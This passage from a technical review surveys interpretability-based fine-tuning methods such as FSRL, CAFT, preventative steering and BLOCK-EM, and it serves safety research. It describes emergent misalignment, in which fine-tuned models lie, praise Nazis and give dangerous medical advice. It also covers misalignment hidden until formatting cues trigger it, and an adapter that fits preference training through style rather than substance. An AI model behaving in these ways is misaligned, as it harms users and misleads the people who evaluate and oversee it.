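| Gemma-2 2B | Ordinary SimPO | 2.19 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 6.09 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Ordinary SimPO | 2.74 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 43.7 | 62.1 | 0.0 |

In the smaller model, FSRL achieved 92% of ordinary SimPO's reduction in loss on the trained objective. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than ordinary SimPO. However, the comparison there used a public model that SimPO's developers trained, so the two runs may differ in more than the method.

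Arithmetic performance collapsed in both FSRL models. In the smaller model, SimPO is probably the cause, since ordinary training did just as much damage. But the larger model could still do arithmetic after ordinary training and lost that ability completely under FSRL. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the SAE's features mix information used in preference training with information used in arithmetic.

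The MMLU gains are probably weak evidence of added knowledge. The untrained 2B model scored 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, yet *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) reports 52% for the same model. It also reports that just restricting the model's output to the four answer letters added almost 4 points. Much of what FSRL and SimPO gained on this test may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

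The damage was worst when the models wrote freely. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges answers to everyday requests, FSRL cut the 9B model's win rate from 34.7% to 0.2% and the 2B model's from 8.5% to 1.0%. The answers ran words together and contained stray asterisks and fragments of other languages. The loss can still be low because SimPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between two existing answers. The adapter can widen that gap by making the rejected answer much less likely, even if the model's own writing gets worse. Ferrao and colleagues think a penalty for drifting from the original model might have prevented the collapse, but did not try one.

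Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a diagnostic tool rather than a rival to full fine-tuning, so its value depends on what people can learn from its list of features.

### What preference training favoured

Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the SAE's feature labels into categories. "Alignment" features concern ideas such as honesty, ethics, harm and refusal, and "style" features concern punctuation, lists, headings and other aspects of presentation. With the adapter, style features rose from 12% to about 42% of the 9B model's active features, while alignment features fell from 19% to about 9%. The 2B model changed in the same way.

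Ferrao and colleagues then tested whether the adapter depended on these features by switching off its adjustments to one category at a time. In the 2B model, switching off the adjustments to alignment features raised the loss only from 2.58 to 2.63, but switching off those to style features raised it to 5.12, which undid 58% of the improvement from training. In the 9B model, switching off the style adjustments undid 21% of the improvement, compared with 6% for alignment. They call this style-hacking because the adapter fit the preference data largely through presentation.

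The reported effect of an average style feature is 37 times that of an average alignment feature in the smaller model and almost 6 times in the larger 9B model. These averages count every feature in a category, including those the adapter rarely adjusts. If the shares above describe the features it actually steers, the 9B adapter steered style features almost five times as often as alignment features, but switching off style features hurt less than four times as much as switching off alignment features. Each use of a style feature would then have mattered slightly less than each use of an alignment feature, and the adapter would have relied more on style overall because it adjusted style features so often. In the smaller model, style features have a much larger effect on either calculation.

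Ferrao and colleagues also used the finding to train new adapters that could not change the style features. TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the 2B model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the 9B model, though the 9B gain is too small to mean much. The 9B model recovered some arithmetic (from 0% to 18.6%), but the 2B model lost most of what it had left (from 7.1% to 2.0%). AlpacaEval win rates rose to 2.9% and 5.6%, still far below those of the untrained models. These results suggest that changes to the listed features were one cause of the incoherent writing. Showing that style in particular was responsible would also require a control that blocks a matched set of random features.

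People did learn something from legible training here, but it is less clear that the lesson applies to preference training in general. Ferrao and colleagues call FSRL a transparent proxy for ordinary preference optimisation, but the two 9B models must have learned partly different things, since one does school maths as well as before and the other cannot do it at all. An adapter confined to one layer might rely on punctuation because punctuation is easy to control from there, while ordinary training can also improve the content. An automated reward model also scored the answers in this preference dataset, so the preference for formatting may reflect that model's scoring more than people's judgments. Researchers could check the proxy by testing whether ordinary SimPO strengthens the same style features.

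### One feature per token

FSRL's feature list is complete but long. The 2B adapter adjusts 95 features per token on average, so a reply of 200 tokens produces about 19,000 entries. Cho and colleagues reduce this to one entry per token with a method they call Control Reinforcement Learning. They also keep the model fixed, but their added network scores the features, picks a single one and adds its direction d to the activation with a constant strength c:

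x_new = x + c·d

The method can only strengthen features. It starts each answer with a small set of available features and adds others once they activate during that answer. This stops the network from settling on the same few features every time. Unlike FSRL, the method is reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The model writes an answer, and the network gets a reward if the answer is correct or, on safety tests, if a classifier judges that the model refused a harmful request.

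The gains in the 2B Gemma model were mostly small. Its GSM8K score rose from 54.6% to 55.7%, and its MMLU score rose from 52.1% to 55.4%. The MMLU gain shrank to 0.4 points when Cho and colleagues compared the method with the untrained model restricted to the four answer letters. Refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 41.5% to 49.1%, but the same classifier gave the training reward and the final scores. Strengthening whichever feature was already most active raised refusals to 48.0% without any learning, and strengthening random features raised them to 45.4%.

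Learned selection helped most clearly on questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, where the given text does not provide enough information to answer. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 65.9%, while steering random features lowered it to 58.4%. The result varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

When Cho and colleagues let the method steer at many layers, refusals on HarmBench reached 87.1%, 38 points more than with one layer. They kept the single-layer version as their main method because a developer can trace each intervention to one feature in one place. Steering at more layers clearly improved performance and reduced transparency, although the shared classifier makes the exact size of the performance gap hard to trust.

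A short record also doesn't guarantee a narrow effect. Applying the network trained on MMLU to GSM8K lowered accuracy by 10.3 points compared with no steering at the same layer, while a network trained on GSM8K barely affected accuracy on MMLU. A hospital could therefore read every entry in the log and recognise every label without knowing that the assistant had become worse at calculating doses.

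### Labels, reconstruction and data selection

The main objection to both methods is that the training record is only as good as the SAE behind it. The labels are the more serious problem, because they describe the texts that activate a feature, while a training record needs to describe what strengthening the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores these two roles separately and finds that features that score highly only on what activates them are relatively poor for steering, even when they look relevant to the concept.

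Cho and colleagues found some mismatches between features' labels and the effects of steering them. In a problem about walking speed, strengthening a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led to the right formula. A feature for the word "vice" and related terms appeared in 11 maths answers that steering corrected and 4 that it made wrong. For a feature labelled "mathematical expressions or equations", the figures were 1 and 10. These counts are small, and the features come from the extremes of a long list, so chance may explain part of the pattern. But Cho and colleagues conclude that labels have limited value for predicting what steering will do.

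FSRL has the same problem. Ferrao and colleagues asked the 2B model about Broadway actors, the names of US states and 1920s music. The same five features ranked highest each time, and their labels included legal proceedings and mathematical notation. A developer who read "legal proceedings" beside an answer about 1920s music would learn very little. Ferrao and colleagues interpret these features as a general push towards heavy formatting, but they also had to read the garbled answers to reach that interpretation.

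Sorting the features into style and alignment adds more error. In a sample of 300 features from the 9B model's SAE, one of the researchers judged 67 to be about style, and the language model found only 23 of them. Only about half of the features it labeled as alignment in either model were labeled correctly. After a conservative correction for false positives, Ferrao and colleagues still found that the average style feature mattered at least 21 times as much as the average alignment feature in the smaller model and 3 times as much in the larger one. This broad conclusion about style averages over thousands of features, so it can hold even if many labels are wrong, but the labels are too unreliable to support a claim about why the assistant gave one particular answer.

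An SAE never reproduces the activation exactly, so if FSRL passed on only the decoder's output, the model would lose whatever the SAE had missed. FSRL adds the missing part back, so the equation for x_new keeps the original x whole and adds only the difference between two decoder outputs. The list of adjustments is therefore exact even if the SAE reconstructs the activation badly.

Poor reconstruction still limits the explanation. The adapter computes its adjustments from x itself, including the part that no feature describes. A log may record that the adapter weakened "speaker plays down a symptom" at a token, but the reason may be in that undescribed part. Ferrao and colleagues do not report how large that part is. Missing features also limit what training can achieve. Control Reinforcement Learning improved short factual answers by only 0.2 points, which Cho and colleagues attribute to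 the SAE's poor coverage of factual recall.

The need for labels may have reduced FSRL's performance. An earlier version used a different SAE, let feature strengths become negative, and adjusted 360 features per token instead of 95. In the 2B model, it reached a preference loss of 2.60, almost the same as the final version's, but kept 44.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 7.1% in the final version. Ferrao and colleagues dropped the earlier SAE because its features had no published explanations, so nobody could have read the record. Since several things changed at once, the comparison can't show that the need for labels caused the drop in accuracy, but a developer would want to rerun it with one change at a time.

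The hospital could also use the features earlier, to choose its training data. It would run each candidate conversation through the original assistant, record which SAE features activate, and keep a set that covers the important situations, such as patients who blame stress or patients who mention a new symptom. It would then fine-tune the assistant in the ordinary way. Besides the random control, a fair test would include a simpler method, such as asking a language model to sort the conversations by topic.

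Data selection puts no direct optimization pressure on the SAE because, like a circuit analysis, it is finished before training begins. The hospital would still have to test the SAE again after training. It would also learn less about the update than from a list of steered features, because the features used for selection describe what was in the conversations, and the assistant may have learned something else from those conversations.

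### A subnetwork that developers can switch off

A developer can also make an update easier to inspect without labelling any part of it. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, compress a learned behaviour into a small part of the weights and then try to switch it off. They first fine-tune a model on example answers in the ordinary way. If ΔW is the resulting change in the weights, the compressed model uses

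W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

where M is a mask of ones and zeros. With all zeros the formula gives back the original model, and with all ones it gives the fully fine-tuned model. This differs from the circuit masks in the previous section, which developers choose before training and then hold fixed. Here, training finds the mask.

The mask gives every row and every column of a weight matrix a gate, and an entry of ΔW survives only if both of its gates are open. If half the row gates and half the column gates close, only a quarter of the entries remain. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss on the task within a set budget. The pressure to close gates grows when the loss is below the budget and eases when it is above. ΔW keeps changing throughout, so the behaviour can move into the entries that remain. In one test, sparsity (the share of the mask set to zero) reached 81% when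 both the gates and ΔW could change, but only 28 to 34% when ΔW was fixed.

To switch the behaviour off, Lin and colleagues leave the weights as they are and add a specially trained input that pushes the subnetwork's activations back towards those of the original model. They tried this on four models with three behaviours: always answering "I don't know", refusing harmful requests, and writing like Shakespeare. The refusal rates were:

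| Model | Sparsity (%) | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Compressed (%) | Switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5 | 32.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 81.4 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3 | 25.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 69.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.4 | 76.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 74.5 |

Compression lowered refusal rates by 1 to 5.5 points. Switching off the subnetwork worked well in three models but left Mistral refusing far more often than it originally did. The fixed answer was easier, as the compressed models gave it at least 97.5% of the time with the subnetwork on and at most 1% of the time with it off. Shakespearean style was much harder to compress. On a scale from 0 to 5, fine-tuning raised the models' style scores to between 0.79 and 1.75, and compression lowered them to between 0.26 and 1.18, even though the style subnetworks were the least sparse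 of the three tasks on every model. Lin and colleagues suggest that a style needs changes across more of the network than a refusal does.

Compression can protect a model's other abilities, but it can also remove improvements. Teaching Mistral to refuse cut its MMLU score from 59.8% to 50.1%, and compressing the update brought the score back to 57.0%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 40.3% to 46.0%, and compression lowered it to 42.2%. Both results make sense if removing most of the update also removes most of its side effects. Using the switch also reduced performance, most of all in the Shakespeare models. DeepSeek's MMLU score fell from 55.4% to 37.4% when Lin and colleagues switched the style off.

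Lin and colleagues say that the subnetwork is necessary for the behaviour "by construction". Every weight outside the mask has its original value, so removing the masked change restores the original model, which did not have the behaviour. The claim is true but weaker than it may seem, because an ordinary LoRA update is necessary in the same sense. Deleting its matrices also restores the original model. Necessity in this sense does not mean that every part of the subnetwork is needed, and the behaviour still depends heavily on the original weights. Because ΔW changed during compression, the subnetwork also may not be where ordinary fine-tuning had put the behaviour.

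The researchers tested whether compression makes the behaviour easier to reverse. They trained the same kind of switch for ordinary fine-tuned models and measured how far the resulting outputs were from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models' next-token probabilities are identical. In all six combinations of model and task, the compressed model ended closer to the original. For refusals in Vicuna, the distance was 0.014, compared with 0.363 without compression. In Mistral, the difference was much smaller, 1.282 compared with 1.424.

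Part of this advantage may come from compression itself, which had already weakened some of the behaviour. The compressed models may therefore have been closer to the original before anyone used the switch, but Lin and colleagues do not report that distance. High sparsity was not essential. In DeepSeek, a mask with 28% sparsity ended at a distance of 0.254, slightly closer than the 0.305 of the mask with 81% sparsity, although the refusal rate fell less with the 28% mask. Compressing the update into a random set of channels of the same size would show whether the learned choice of channels matters.

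If the hospital used this method to teach its assistant to stand by sound advice, it would know which weights held the new behaviour and could turn it off for an audit. But anyone else with full access to the model could look for those weights too. Lin and colleagues warn that concentrating a safety behaviour in a small subnetwork leaves attackers fewer weights to target, and they suggest keeping such updates spread out or not releasing the compressed models.

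## Blocking an unwanted concept during fine-tuning

Developers may be able to name a concept that an update should avoid even when they can't say which components or features it should use. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes that concept's directions from the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn the new behaviour using other concepts. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) reports that CAFT cut a serious side effect of fine-tuning tenfold without making the model worse at the trained task. Researchers at Anthropic had similar success with the opposite approach, adding an unwanted direction during training.

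Good evidence shows that both methods change how models behave. Researchers know much less about what happens to the blocked concept inside the finished model. In one of the few direct tests, which used a related method, the unwanted behaviour came back through other directions.

### Emergent misalignment

The side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in many other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that revealed it in 2025. Researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

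The size of the effect depends on the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08% of the time before training, 4% of the time after training on insecure code, and 20 to 26% of the time after training on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found the effect after reinforcement learning. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), seemingly minor properties of the training data changed the result a great deal, so a remedy that works on one dataset may not work on another.

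Casademunt and colleagues concede that adding training examples of good behaviour probably works better than CAFT when developers can do it. They designed CAFT for cases where developers can't, such as when a model behaves well in testing but badly once people use it.

### Removing a direction during training

CAFT starts by searching for candidate directions. In a summary of their experiments, Casademunt and colleagues describe two ways to find them. One is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, and apply PCA to the differences between their activations. The other way is to rank the features of an SAE. Neither needs examples of the misbehaviour the developer hopes to prevent, because both use only the training data or the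 fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts.

A person then reads the texts that score highest and lowest on each candidate direction and picks those that represent something unwanted. For the models trained on insecure code, some of the selected directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. A language model can do this instead, but Casademunt and colleagues found it less reliable than a person.

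The developer then fine-tunes the model while projecting the selected directions out of the activations:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are the selected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Vᵀh measures how much of each direction h contains, and multiplying by V turns those amounts back into a vector to subtract. Suppose there is one direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = (2, 1). Then vᵀh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

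h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has no component along v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Later layers therefore receive no information from that direction.

The projection also changes the gradients, which are used to adjust each layer. If g is the gradient with respect to h′, the gradient that reaches h is g − VVᵀg. With g = (1, 0), this is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which again has no component along v. This gradient doesn't push the layers before the projection to strengthen or weaken the concept at that point, though the concept may still change as a side effect of other learning.

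After training, the developer removes the projection, so the model can use the direction again, including in any parts that already used it before fine-tuning. If the hospital projected out "user wants reassurance" while training its assistant, the finished assistant could still recognise an anxious patient. The projection would only have made training less likely to build the new behaviour on that concept.

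### What CAFT achieved

Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B on insecure code. CAFT with PCA directions reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in the Qwen model and 6-fold in the Mistral model. SAE directions also reduced the rate, but by less. Both models could still write insecure code, as they were trained to do.

A method could reduce misalignment just by making the model learn less. To check this, Casademunt and colleagues stopped some ordinary training runs early and compared the resulting models with CAFT models that wrote equally vulnerable code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned. They also compared the directions people had chosen with random directions and with top-ranked directions nobody had interpreted, a control missing from several studies of circuit masks and feature steering. In the Qwen model, the chosen directions reduced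 misalignment more than either alternative, which is good evidence that interpreting the directions helped.

The choice of task makes the result harder to interpret. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues argue that when the goal is to teach a model a narrow bad habit without it spreading, any method that limits generalisation will look good. But developers usually want what they teach to generalise. A hospital that trains its assistant to give firm advice about chest pain and fainting would want it to do the same for a stiff neck with a fever.

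CAFT's other two tests partly answer this objection, because a model can pass them only by generalising correctly. In the gender-bias task, the model has to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun. Every training example matches a stereotype about the person's profession, so the model could do equally well by learning either the grammar or the stereotype. The test examples reverse the stereotype, so a model that relied on it fails. In the double multiple-choice task, each prompt contains two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, and the model has to learn which one to ignore.

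After ordinary fine-tuning, models failed the gender-bias test and most versions of the double multiple-choice test. On these tests, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than PCA directions. In an earlier workshop paper by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, ablating SAE features removed the gender shortcut completely and worked in 10 of the 16 double multiple-choice settings.

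One failure involved a pair of grammar questions, about subject-verb agreement and pronouns. Casademunt and colleagues found it difficult to isolate separate features for these closely related concepts. The hospital could have the same trouble separating "wants reassurance" from "is frightened", and it would want the assistant to respond to the second.

Both rules fit every training example in these tasks, so the model can't learn from the data which one to follow. A person supplies that information by choosing which concept to block, and interpretability lets them act on the choice. The method therefore depends heavily on whether that person has correctly identified what the directions represent.

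### Adding the unwanted direction instead

The persona vectors that developers can use to screen training data come from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They found each vector by prompting a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and subtracting the average activations:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h with its opposite)

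Preventative steering adds αv to the activations throughout fine-tuning, where v is the vector for the unwanted trait and α sets the strength, and stops when training ends. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine because the vector supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with datasets that would otherwise have made the models evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Preventative steering limited these changes with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtracting the vector after training also suppressed the traits but lowered MMLU scores.

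Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested whether a model had learned what its developers wanted to teach, which MMLU can't show. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. With just enough preventative steering to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%, 14 points lower than without it. Preventative steering was still clearly better than subtracting the vector after training, which reduced hallucination equally but left accuracy at 37%.

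Kaczér and colleagues independently tested the method on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The last two columns show how often the model gave the kind of bad answer that the training data contained.

| Training data | General misalignment, ordinary (%) | General misalignment, steered (%) | Trained behaviour, ordinary (%) | Trained behaviour, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
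| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering nearly eliminated general misalignment, but on three of the four datasets it also blocked much of the trained behaviour. A developer whose data contains bad advice by mistake would welcome the loss of that behaviour. But the results also show that insecure code, the standard example, gives unusually strong support to the claim that a method can stop misalignment from spreading without affecting the trained task. Each figure comes from a single training run.

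Performance on harmless tasks suffered less. Steering did not reduce the model's ability to learn algebra with redefined operators, and with steering the model scored 48.8% on questions in Faroese, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, adding an evil vector stopped the model from improving. Without the vector, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on school maths problems. It stayed at 66% with a weak vector and fell to 38% with a strong one, an effect Kaczér and colleagues call catastrophic. This is probably because the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning and the vector distorts them, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the answers are fixed. If the hospital trained its assistant by reward, it could not assume that the method was safe.

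### Why opposite changes can have the same effect

In the worked example, CAFT moves the reading along v from 2 to 0, while preventative steering with a strength of 2 would move it from 2 to 4. It seems odd that these opposite changes can both stop a model from acquiring a trait.

Part of the explanation may be that zero isn't a neutral value. Suppose the original model's activations usually have a value of −2 along an "evil" direction v. Setting that value to 0 moves the activations 2 units towards evil, just as adding 2v would. The persona-vector researchers suspect that CAFT works this way for some traits.

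The CAFT researchers later tested the idea by separating the method's two effects. In one of their two models, projecting the directions out of the activations but not the gradients worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other model, this did not reduce misalignment at all, but projecting the directions out of only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. CAFT therefore seems to act like preventative steering in some models and to work by cutting off the training signal in others, and nobody has yet explained which models will respond in which way.

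Steering a model away from an unwanted persona during training can make it more misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona while training it on harmful medical data. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered the rate. To fit the data despite the steering, training probably had to push the weights further towards the persona, and that change remained when the steering stopped. Projecting the persona direction out lowered misalignment on the same data. The experiment used only one random seed for each condition, but the result fits the explanation of why adding the vector helps.

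In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers and measured the cosine between the trait vector v and −∂L/∂h, the direction in which training would move the activations to reduce the loss L. Without steering, the cosine was positive, so training was making the model more evil. Adding the evil vector made the cosine negative, so training pushed the activations away from evil. When they forced the component of −∂L/∂h along v to be positive or negative, the model acquired more or less of the trait, as they had predicted. But removing this component only weakened the protection that steering gave, so something else must contribute.

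This only partly supports the comparison with a vaccine. If the vector simply replaced the changes that training would otherwise make to the weights, the model should fit the evil data better while the vector is present. But at the strengths that protected the model, the vector could make the fit worse. Steering also reduced evil that was already there. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be evil, then trained it further on evil data. The trait ended 61 points lower on a 100-point scale when they steered during the further training than when they didn't. Similarly, Chen and Arditi trained on correct medical answers, which don't encourage sycophancy or fabrication, and steering still reduced both to nearly zero.

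Grant and colleagues also tested a random vector of the same length as the evil vector. After training on strongly evil data, the model kept 98% of the trait with the random vector and 95% with a sycophancy vector. The evil vector cut the trait from about 92 points to about 33, so the effect depends on what the vector represents.

### Costs that general benchmarks miss

To see whether steering blocks only the unwanted trait, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters. An ideal method would let the model learn the capitals but not the evil. After ordinary training, 99% of the model's text was in capitals. Steering reduced the evil score from 92 to 38, but it also reduced the capitals to 51%. Stronger steering blocked both almost completely. If a hospital steered its assistant against sycophancy, the assistant might also fail to learn the doctors' habit of asking about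 medication.

Riché and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in nine settings, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one, the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering offered one of the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did worse. Riché and colleagues took their CAFT directions from different data than the original study, which may have put CAFT at a disadvantage. The results also varied a lot between settings and had wide margins of error, so the ranking could easily change.

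Steering during fine-tuning can change a model's safety while barely changing its general scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or made-up answers, and steered against each trait at a range of strengths. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any set of runs, and the answers stayed coherent. But when they steered against made-up answers, the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. Made-up answers declined much less, and the score for that trait stayed between 70 and 95% even at the strongest setting.

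A fall in successful attacks is welcome, but it means the vector affects refusals more than the trait it is named after. Training on made-up answers had made the models much easier to attack, and steering may have helped partly by undoing some of that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and some were harmful. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest, another refusal benchmark, rose from 42% to 59%, even though HarmBench attacks succeeded as often as before.

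Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and steered at one layer. Chen and Arditi, who suppressed invention completely, had steered at every layer. Steering at fewer layers may explain why suppression was so much weaker in the later study, although the datasets also differed.

### Where the blocked concept goes

CAFT's interpreted directions help a developer explain what ordinary fine-tuning changed. If training on insecure code strengthens directions for crime and secrecy, the model has probably learned something more general than bad programming, and the comparison with random directions supports this. CAFT also gives the developer a record of which directions it blocked during training.

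Neither shows what the finished model does with the concept. The results Casademunt and colleagues summarise concern behaviour, such as misaligned answers, vulnerable code and accuracy when a shortcut stops working. They warn that the blocked subspace might be "leaky", so that the model learns the unwanted concept some other way. Even with perfect blocking, the model might learn a different bad generalisation that nobody anticipated.

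In the worked example, the concept could leak through if the model also represents it along a second direction, (1, 0), which is about 53 degrees from v. Projecting out v turns this direction into (0.64, −0.48), which still has 80% of the original length, so training can use what is left.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for this kind of rerouting. Their method penalises SAE features instead of projecting them out. They selected 20 features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B by their effects. Strengthening a selected feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This avoids some of the trouble with labels that describe only the texts that activate a feature. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

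λ Σ max(z_k − z_k,original, 0)²

where z_k is the strength of feature k in the model during training and z_k,original is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. If a feature rises from 1 to 1.5, it adds 0.25λ to the loss. If it falls to 0.5, it adds nothing. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse penalty.

The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. Performance on the trained task fell by 4% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features, or the features that changed most during training, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. These results came from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

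They then tried to find out how the misalignment had returned. Freezing every layer after layer 20 did not prevent it, so later layers weren't needed to work around the block. When they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's as each token was generated, the misalignment disappeared, so the cause was already present at that layer. They searched that layer again and found other features that could control the behaviour, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence that the old features had kept their meanings. The behaviour had probably moved outside the original 20 directions, as one would expect if training makes whichever change is easiest.

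CAFT may be less prone to this than BLOCK-EM. Training can reduce BLOCK-EM's penalty by lowering particular feature readings, while CAFT's loss doesn't depend on the blocked directions. But both methods let training use any direction outside the chosen set, so the result is a strong reason to test CAFT models over longer runs.

Behavioural tests can also miss remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22% when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in its training data. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove this kind of hidden misalignment from models trained only on insecure code. Hidden misalignment also remained after inoculation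 prompting, which resembles preventative steering but uses an instruction to misbehave instead of a vector. Prompts that looked like the instruction could later trigger the misalignment, even when they meant the opposite.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test CAFT or preventative steering, but Grant and colleagues give one reason to test preventative steering. When they changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, most of the evil behaviour that remained after steering disappeared. That behaviour was therefore mostly tied to the training context, and a test in a different context would have made steering look more effective than it was.

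If the hospital used CAFT, it would need to test its assistant on conversations both like and unlike those used in training. It would also need to compare the readings along V after training with those from before training and those from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. Projecting V out of the finished assistant would show whether its behaviour still depended on those directions. The hospital could also use a new probe to look for the concept elsewhere in the model. Finding it would not mean that CAFT had failed, because the assistant has to detect that a patient wants reassurance in order to be kind about sending them to hospital.

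## Fine-tuning models to give faithful explanations

The methods so far train a model to behave better, and any transparency they add comes from how they restrict the update. Developers can also train for transparency directly, by teaching the model to give each output a faithful explanation, one that names what actually caused the output. The effect on performance varies a lot. Compared with its ordinarily fine-tuned counterpart, one such model lost 12 points of accuracy, while another did better on both performance and interpretability.

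### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model doesn't have to become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate, though many researchers assume it does. Her evidence is strongest for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

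Rudin also thinks interpretability can improve accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. But models that people could read helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting those problems significantly improved its predictions.

Later work offers a reason why simple models often do so well. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some family whose loss L is close to that of the best one:

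L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a large Rashomon set must, under weak assumptions, contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, considers the lack of a trade-off well established for tabular data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds an old credit-scoring example in which every model with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on the test data.

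Fine-tuned language models are a harder case. Rudin is more cautious about images, where deep learning has a large advantage, and raw text, like raw images, has no predefined features. The theory is also only that a good simple model exists, while fine-tuning has to reach one from a particular opaque model with limited data. Rudin also warns that people can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse, and some of the experiments below come close to doing this.

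### Deciding through concepts that people chose

*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) presents a model that can make decisions only through concepts defined by people. The model uses written accounts of car accidents from a global insurance company to decide whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. An insurer is allowed to base this decision on who ran a red light but not on a driver's nationality, and it cannot check which of these an ordinary language model used.

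An expert defined four concepts for each of the two drivers: liable, not liable, took defensive action, and took none. Two outside firms then marked passages that expressed these eight concepts in 2,000 accounts.

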